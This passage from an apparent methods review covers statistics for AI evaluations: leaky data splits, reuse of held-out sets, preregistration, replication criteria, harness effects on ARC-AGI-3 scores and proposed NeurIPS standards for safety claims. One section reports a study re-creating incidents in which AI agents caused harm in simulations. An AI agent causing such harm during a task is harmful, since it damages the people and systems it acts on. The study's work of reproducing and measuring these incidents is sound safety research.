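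However, that average describes the procedure of picking a wording rather than any one wording, since the two searches may pick different ones. Swapping the halves helps less when testing particular hypotheses. If a hypothesis must be significant in both halves in the same direction, swapping changes nothing, because the same hypotheses pass either way. If the evaluator instead accepts any hypothesis found in one half and confirmed in the other, the second pass creates another opportunity for a false positive, so the correction has to cover both sets of tests.

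### When the halves share sources

The confirmation half can reliably catch a false finding only if its random variation is independent of the discovery half's. Sources shared between the halves break this independence. Suppose templates that appear in both halves account for half of the random variation in each result. A false finding from the discovery half then has about an 18% chance of being confirmed, instead of 2.5%. Of the five false findings among 100 candidates, about one would be confirmed, even if each test correctly allowed for the grouping of items within its own half.

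Qiu reports making this mistake in a first analysis of school mathematics templates. The templates come in three levels of difficulty, and Qiu divided them at random within each level. No template appeared on both sides of a split, but templates at different levels derive from the same 100 original questions. In each of the 20 random splits, between 28 and 37 original questions had templates on both sides, which was nearly all of the about 35 original questions in the pilot data.

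Qiu then repeated the analysis with a split by original question. The main predictions, about single attempts, hardly changed. For the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, the estimated correlation between variants of a template fell from 0.42 to 0.28, and the corrected intervals for the most concentrated design contained the true score 76% of the time instead of 80%. The leak may not explain all of these drops, because the new pilot also had fewer distinct questions, 15 instead of about 35. A clean pilot with 24 questions again gave an estimated correlation of 0.42. Still, the leaky split made the correction look better than the clean one did, and readers of the first version could not have noticed this.

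Evaluators therefore need to identify what items have in common before dividing them. Wang and Song kept each public figure and its control names together. Pope and colleagues kept all answers to a prompt together. This mattered most for the misconception questions, which had only 817 prompts with 20 to 100 answers each. Similar prompts on the same topic could still fall on opposite sides of the split, so their tests on other topics are a useful check. For the model trained on reasoning, the average AUC fell only from 0.74 to 0.69 when they applied its descriptions of attitudes to other topics.

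### A held-out set that makes decisions

Held-out data also becomes less reliable for confirming findings as it is reused. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a program that improves an AI agent through repeated small repairs. The agent answers questions about long chat histories from LongMemEval-S, a benchmark with 500 questions. The program analyzes the agent's failures on 50 questions and has a language model write a repair, usually a change to the agent's prompt. If the repair helps on those 50 questions, the program tests it on 100 held-out questions and adopts it unless accuracy there falls.

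The same 100 questions then supply the final measure of improvement. Nakajima ran the program five times, each with a different random split.

| Random seed | Repairs tried on the held-out set | Repairs adopted | Answers fixed | Answers broken | Net gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 points | 0.039 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 5 points | 0.180 |
| 11 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 points | 0.109 |
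| 5 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 1 | 10 points | 0.006 |
| 101 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 point | 1.000 |

The gate is lenient, since a useless repair that changed 12 of the 100 answers at random would pass it 61% of the time. The useless repairs that passed would show an average gain of about 2 points on those questions. Using the gate once does modest harm. For the run with seed 7, a useless repair has a 1.9% chance of fixing ten or more of 12 changed answers, or 3.1% if it has passed the gate.

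Repeated use makes the harm harder to calculate. Each new repair builds on a version of the agent selected partly using the same 100 questions, so later decisions depend on earlier ones. Nakajima discloses this and warns that it can raise the false-positive rate. Passing the gate can also be weak evidence of improvement. In the run with seed 101, six repairs passed one after another, but the agent ended one point better than it began. Nakajima blames the threshold of zero, because the agent's score can vary by 2 to 4 points between runs, and proposes a stricter threshold and a rule for stopping when progress levels off.

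Those changes would make the gate's decisions about repairs more reliable, but the final score would still come from questions that had influenced the result. The usual solution is to hold back a third set of questions until the end. Each run used only 150 of the 500 questions, so the other 350 could have served as this set. With the same rate of changed answers, they would also have cut the standard error of the gain from about 3.5 points to 1.9.

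The five runs also drew their held-out sets from one pool, so they are not five separate replications. Any two sets of 100 share about 20 questions on average, and all five cover only about 340 different questions. Combining the runs gives 43 answers fixed and 13 broken (p = 0.00007), but that calculation counts repeated questions as new evidence. Nakajima presents the combined result only as a description and relies on the separate runs. After correction for five tests, only the run with seed 5 remains significant, and that run had already used its held-out set to decide four adoptions. Still, the consistent direction of the results suggests that the program usually finds helpful repairs for this model on this benchmark.

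### Preregistration

Preregistration lets researchers show that the results didn't shape their hypothesis, without dividing the data. Before anyone looks at the data, they file a dated plan that states the hypothesis, outcome, sample size, exclusions and test. All the data can go into one test, so if the full sample gives 80% power to detect an effect, the test keeps that 80% instead of falling to 51% or less. The plan also fixes the number of tests, which makes Holm's correction straightforward.

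The more specific a plan is, the better it protects against selective reporting. If researchers plan to compare two models on "harmful behaviour" but don't specify the scorer, the prompts or how to treat refusals, they can still try several versions and report the best. Public benchmarks add another problem, because researchers often know how similar models scored before they write the plan.

Wang and Song combined the two safeguards by writing their plan after the exploration and before the confirmation. They archived a hash of the plan, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the text. A hash shows that a plan is unaltered, but outsiders can verify when the researchers wrote it only if an independent party recorded the date. For their central question, whether models fill gaps from memory, they could have preregistered a single test on all 995 groups. Splitting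 the data did little harm to this test, because the effect was so large that the 695 held-out groups alone gave an interval of 13 to 19 points. They needed the exploration to find effects that few people would have predicted, such as a brief meeting with a celebrity raising an applicant's leadership rating.

A hypothesis formed after seeing the results can't be preregistered for the same data. For example, the pooled analysis of partial progress in Hong and colleagues' biology trial can suggest a hypothesis to register for another trial, but the same 153 participants can't be used to test it. Most AI evaluators can get new data more easily, since they can often write new prompts and run the model again for far less than it costs to recruit and train people. Such an evaluator can explore all the existing data, register any hypothesis that emerges, and collect a new confirmation set large enough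 to detect the effect.

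## Independent replication by new runs, new items and other teams

A new confirmation set protects a team against mistaking a chance result for a real effect. But the team will normally reuse the same prompts, code and scorer, and any mistake in them will affect both sets of results. A successful replication therefore rules out more sources of error when the replicators change more of the setup.

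### What each kind of replication can expose

| What changes | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| New attempts on the same items | A lucky set of answers | An unrepresentative set of items, a wrong answer key, faulty code |
| New items from the same process | A lucky set of items, or answers the model memorised in training | Flaws in how the items are written, run and scored |
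| Another model | A result peculiar to one model | Any flaw that affects all models alike |
| Another team with its own code and scorer | Bugs, settings and judgement calls of the first team | Flaws in whatever both teams share, often the items |

Replicators can combine these changes. Epoch AI's reruns of GPQA-Diamond, for example, were new attempts by another team on the same items.

A replication that changes several things at once is more convincing if it succeeds but harder to interpret if it fails. Suppose another team writes new items, builds its own scorer, tests a newer model and finds no effect. The original finding may have been chance, or any of the three changes may have removed a real effect. It is usually better to rerun the original materials first and then change one thing at a time. New items may also be accidentally harder than the old ones. Running a few older models on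 both sets helps distinguish a harder test from a failed replication.

### When a replication has succeeded

Statistical significance, the usual criterion for a successful replication, is a poor test because real effects often fail it. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 is 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect equals that estimate, replications of the same size will scatter around it, and half will fall below the significance threshold. A second significant result is more likely if the first was stronger.

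| Original p-value | Chance of significance at the same sample size | Sample needed for 80% power | Sample needed if the true effect is half the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 2.0 times the original | 8.2 times |
| 0.01 | 73% | 1.2 times | 4.7 times |
| 0.005 | 80% | 1.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 0.001 | 91% | 0.7 times | 2.9 times |

The third column is the original sample size multiplied by (2.80/z)², where z is the original estimate divided by its standard error. The last column is safer to use, because first estimates that reach significance tend to be exaggerated.

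A better criterion compares the two estimates directly. If the original estimate is d₁ and the new one d₂, the test is

z = (d₁ − d₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

and a value beyond ±1.96 means that the two results differ by more than chance would normally allow. Suppose one model leads another by 10 points in the first test and 6 points in the second, each with a standard error of 4. The first lead is significant (p = 0.01) and the second is not (p = 0.13), so by the usual criterion the replication failed. But the two leads differ by only 4 points, with a 95% interval from −7 to +15, and their average is 8 points with a standard error of 2.8 (p = 0.005). The evidence that the first model is better has become stronger.

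Imprecise results are hard to contradict with this comparison. Suppose an original result has a p-value of 0.05 and a replication of the same size finds an effect of exactly zero. The two estimates are only 1.39 standard errors apart (p = 0.17), so they count as compatible. Replicators therefore also need to check whether the new interval rules out effects large enough to matter.

The size of a replication should therefore depend mostly on the smallest effect that would matter, and little on the original estimate. If the 10-point lead came from 200 items and a lead of 5 points would still be important, the replication needs a standard error of 5/2.80, or about 1.8 points, which takes about 1,000 items. This replication has an 80% chance of finding a significant lead if the true lead is 5 points. If there is no true lead, it has the same chance of producing an interval entirely below 5 points.

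### A signal of 0.702 and then 0.531

Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, reports a replication that shows how much the criterion matters. The study covers systems that search a collection of documents and give the model the passages they find along with the question. Lathkar compared a cheap system with a more expensive one that searches a network of linked facts, and looked for a signal of when to use the expensive one. On questions that require three facts in sequence, the expensive system was more likely to do better when the model's answer from the cheap system sounded more confident, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

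On 160 questions, this signal had an AUC of 0.702, where 0.5 is chance. Lathkar then drew 200 other three-step questions from a different part of the same benchmark, MuSiQue. On these the AUC was 0.531, with a one-sided p-value of 0.235. Lathkar calls the result a "weak positive replication".

This reading has some support. The new estimate is on the same side of 0.5 as the old one, and the new questions were less suitable for the test. Their correct answers averaged 1.3 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 4.2 in the original set. The scoring measure counts the words that an answer shares with the correct one, so a full-sentence answer scores close to zero when the correct answer is "635". The cheap system averaged 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether the expensive system counted as improving on a question therefore depended largely on whether it happened to give a short answer,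 and such noise would pull the AUC towards 0.5.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the original AUC of 0.702 and the replication AUC of 0.531. By a standard formula, their standard errors are about 0.041 and 0.042, which gives 95% intervals of 0.62 to 0.78 and 0.45 to 0.61. The difference of 0.171 has an interval from about 0.06 to 0.29 (p ≈ 0.004). The replication was also large enough to detect the original signal. If the true AUC had been 0.702, a test on 200 questions would have had a more than 99% chance of producing a significant result. Even with a signal half as strong, the chance would have been about 78%.

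Lathkar argues that the matching direction is meaningful because a null or reversed effect would have been easy to detect. But with no signal, the AUC would still exceed 0.5 in half of all replications, and 0.531 is well within one standard error of chance.

Noisy labels could explain the drop only if they were extremely noisy. Random labeling errors multiply the distance between an AUC and 0.5 by 1 − a − b, where a and b are the shares of wrong labels in the two groups. About 42% of the labels in each group would have to be wrong to lower the AUC from 0.702 to 0.531, and at 50% the labels would carry no information. About 22% would be enough to lower it to 0.61, the top of the new interval. If the labels were that bad, the replication would be uninformative about the signal instead of weakly positive.

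The low scores may also be due to the document index. The replication searched the same 6,958 documents as the original study, and if those were collected for the original questions, the cheap system had little chance of finding the answers to the new ones. The contrast with the original scores is also uncertain. Lathkar lists the cheap system's original score as 0.195, but in the main results that is its average over four benchmarks, and its score on MuSiQue is 0.083.

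The most reasonable conclusion is that the size of the effect did not replicate and that whether the effect exists on new questions remains uncertain. Lathkar could easily test the explanation by rescoring both sets of stored answers with a measure suited to short answers. Neither the abstract nor the list of limitations mentions the second result, so someone who read only those parts would not know that the question arises.

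The study's central claim also depends on comparing levels of significance. When Lathkar gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 one correct intermediate fact, the AUC rose from 0.613 to 0.656, and its significance went from two stars to three. Lathkar takes this as evidence that partial information makes confident errors more common. But the rise of 0.043 would be significant only if the sampling errors of the two AUCs, which come from the same 160 questions, had a correlation of nearly 0.9.

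Replication on other models gave mixed results. With one fact, the AUC fell from 0.570 to 0.526 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.616 to 0.591 for Llama-3.1-8B. Scoring the same answers with a fuller measure of confidence reversed the pattern, so that Sonnet's AUC fell and Haiku's rose. Lathkar attributes the differences between models to their capability, theorizing that weaker models need more facts before they become overconfident. That may be right, but Lathkar adjusted the theory to fit these results, so it should be tested on new ones. Lathkar predicts that on six-step questions the signal should peak after two facts, but has not yet run that test.

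### Two scores on the same games

Some evaluations disagree for reasons other than sampling. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. The score reflects how few actions the model needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the program that shows the model each state of the game and passes its moves back. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed for its models. The headline scores also come from runs that allowed the model different amounts of reasoning, so comparisons within a row of this table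 are fairer.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 36 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 60 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 81 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 62 points |

More games would narrow the interval around each score but would not close the gap between the two harnesses. A second team using the Standard harness would probably get a score near 62.7% and consider the result confirmed, and a team using the other harness would confirm a score near 99%. New attempts could answer smaller questions about the table, such as whether Astra really does better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little.

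Both scores are correct, and ARC Prize now reports both. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a mistake. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. The technology news site admits that its own launch coverage did the same. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, compared with Sol's 7.8%.

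A rerun by another team had already shown how much the harness matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how staff examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in July. They noticed that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. They rebuilt the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise old messages, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

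OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the explanation is credible because its staff identified the specific settings, and ARC Prize later found a large gap in the same direction when it tested Astra both ways. A team with no stake in the outcome might never have looked for the cause. Rerunning an evaluation with different code is most useful when the two teams then work out why their results differ.

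### Retrying only the failures

The number of replications that succeed also depends on which results researchers try to replicate. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) re-created publicly reported incidents in which AI agents caused harm. They built 108 simulated versions and ran five current models three times on each. They counted a re-creation as successful if the reported harm occurred in at least one run.

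| Stage | Newly reproduced | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main runs with five current models | 57 | 57 of 108 (53%) |
| Unchanged, with older or weaker models | 23 | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| In later rounds, most with changes to the simulation | 16 | 96 of 108 (89%) |

Only the 51 failures from the main runs went on to the later stages, so the success rate could rise but never fall. Suppose every re-creation had a 2% chance of harm in any one run. After 15 runs each, about 26% would have produced harm at least once. Repeating only the failures would raise the total to 45% after another 15 runs and 60% after a third round, although nothing about the models or the simulations had changed. If the researchers instead repeated the successes for another 15 runs each, only about a quarter would produce harm again.

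Before each retry, Wang and colleagues diagnosed the failure from the transcripts, allowed only changes that the original report supported, and applied the same changes to control versions without the suspected cause. Repairing the simulation makes sense because it is often the source of the failure, as when an agent runs out of turns before it reaches the harmful step. But a flaw in the simulation can also produce a success, and Wang and colleagues did not examine the successes in the same way.

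The 53% is the share of incidents that at least one of five current models repeated in the simulations as first built. The 89% is the share that some model repeated after a search for the conditions that would produce the harm, and nearly a quarter of those 96 successes came from older or weaker models. The abstract gives only the 89%, but the researchers take the five current models' harm rates from the main runs alone, so the retries do not inflate those rates.

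They also ran 30 repeats of each of the 15 re-creations that the paper discusses by name, whether or not they had originally produced harm. All the repeats used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Every re-creation that had produced harm with that model did so again, and the rest still produced none. This is good evidence that the original outcomes were stable for those 15, but they were not selected at random, so the other 93 could be less stable.

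### Proposed standards for safety claims

Independent replication seems to be rare in AI safety research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim (95% interval for the share that did: 0% to 27.8%). Navaie was the only coder, and the measure misses replications published after the original paper, as most would be. The result is therefore better evidence that authors rarely obtain outside checks before publishing than that replication is rare.

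*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, require more of papers arguing that a highly capable general-purpose model is below a threshold of concern, adequately protected or suitable for release. Authors would list each such claim, the materials needed to evaluate it, and the exact system tested, such as a launch version or one trained to refuse less. They would also report uncertainty for every numerical safety claim. How strong a claim they could make would depend on who can inspect the evidence.

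| Level of disclosure | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or substitutes, and version identifiers | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| Controlled | Private access for a confidential panel or approved auditors, with a public summary | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | A public explanation of why even confidential review is impossible | Context only, and no claim that a model is safe enough to release |

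The controlled level is for hazardous test items. Publishing a set of questions about making biological weapons could help an attacker and would let developers train on it, but a few cleared reviewers can examine it without either risk. At the restricted level, a developer could not use secret evidence at NeurIPS to argue that a model is below a danger threshold, even if that evidence is sound. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this because they think a claim that no outsider can examine should carry less weight.

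Findings on closed models are harder to replicate. Another team can usually query a released model, but safety evaluations often use a version without its normal safeguards, which only the developer can provide. The proposal would at least require authors to identify that version. Developers also retire models, sometimes before anyone has tried to replicate a finding, and an identifier is then of little use. If the developer has kept the model's answers, other researchers can still rescore them, but they can't collect new ones. They can test the successor, but that is a replication on a different model, and a failure would neither confirm nor refute the original finding. Findings on models with downloadable weights avoid this problem.

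Checking an evaluation also takes money and time. One run of Astra in ARC Prize's Standard harness at maximum effort cost $26,098, and the 12 runs in the table of its scores cost about $359,000 in total. A replication large enough to be informative can need several times the original sample. Confidential review would need secure facilities and legal agreements that NeurIPS does not yet have, and the proposed panel of five to seven members would begin with at most five papers per conference cycle. The first stage is much easier, since it adds only five questions to the checklist that authors already complete and takes a few hours for papers that make safety claims.

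Vishwarupe and colleagues consider several objections. One that seems especially serious is that companies would publish their safety papers elsewhere. They reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, and that refusing to meet even the controlled standard is itself informative. This may hold for research papers, but developers also make claims on their own websites about whether a model is safe to release, and a conference rule would not cover those.

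The other objection is that the panel might leak sensitive material or be too close to the companies it reviews. The proposal would exclude anyone who had collaborated with the authors in the past five years and keep records of who had access. The exclusion protects independence but shrinks an already small pool of reviewers. The proposal also relies on government institutes and organisations such as METR to host the reviews. Some of these already evaluate developers' models before release, so a host could be reviewing a claim that cites its own work.

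The proposal would make replication possible but would not ensure that anyone does it. Reviewers would check that the materials are present and adequate, but a result can fail on new items even when the materials are adequate. Requiring replication would close that gap but would be hard to justify for every paper. For example, a sample eight times the original is a lot to require for a minor finding with a p-value of 0.05. The case for requiring it is much stronger when a developer relies on a single evaluation to release a model, because a false result could then cause far more harm than a delay of some weeks.
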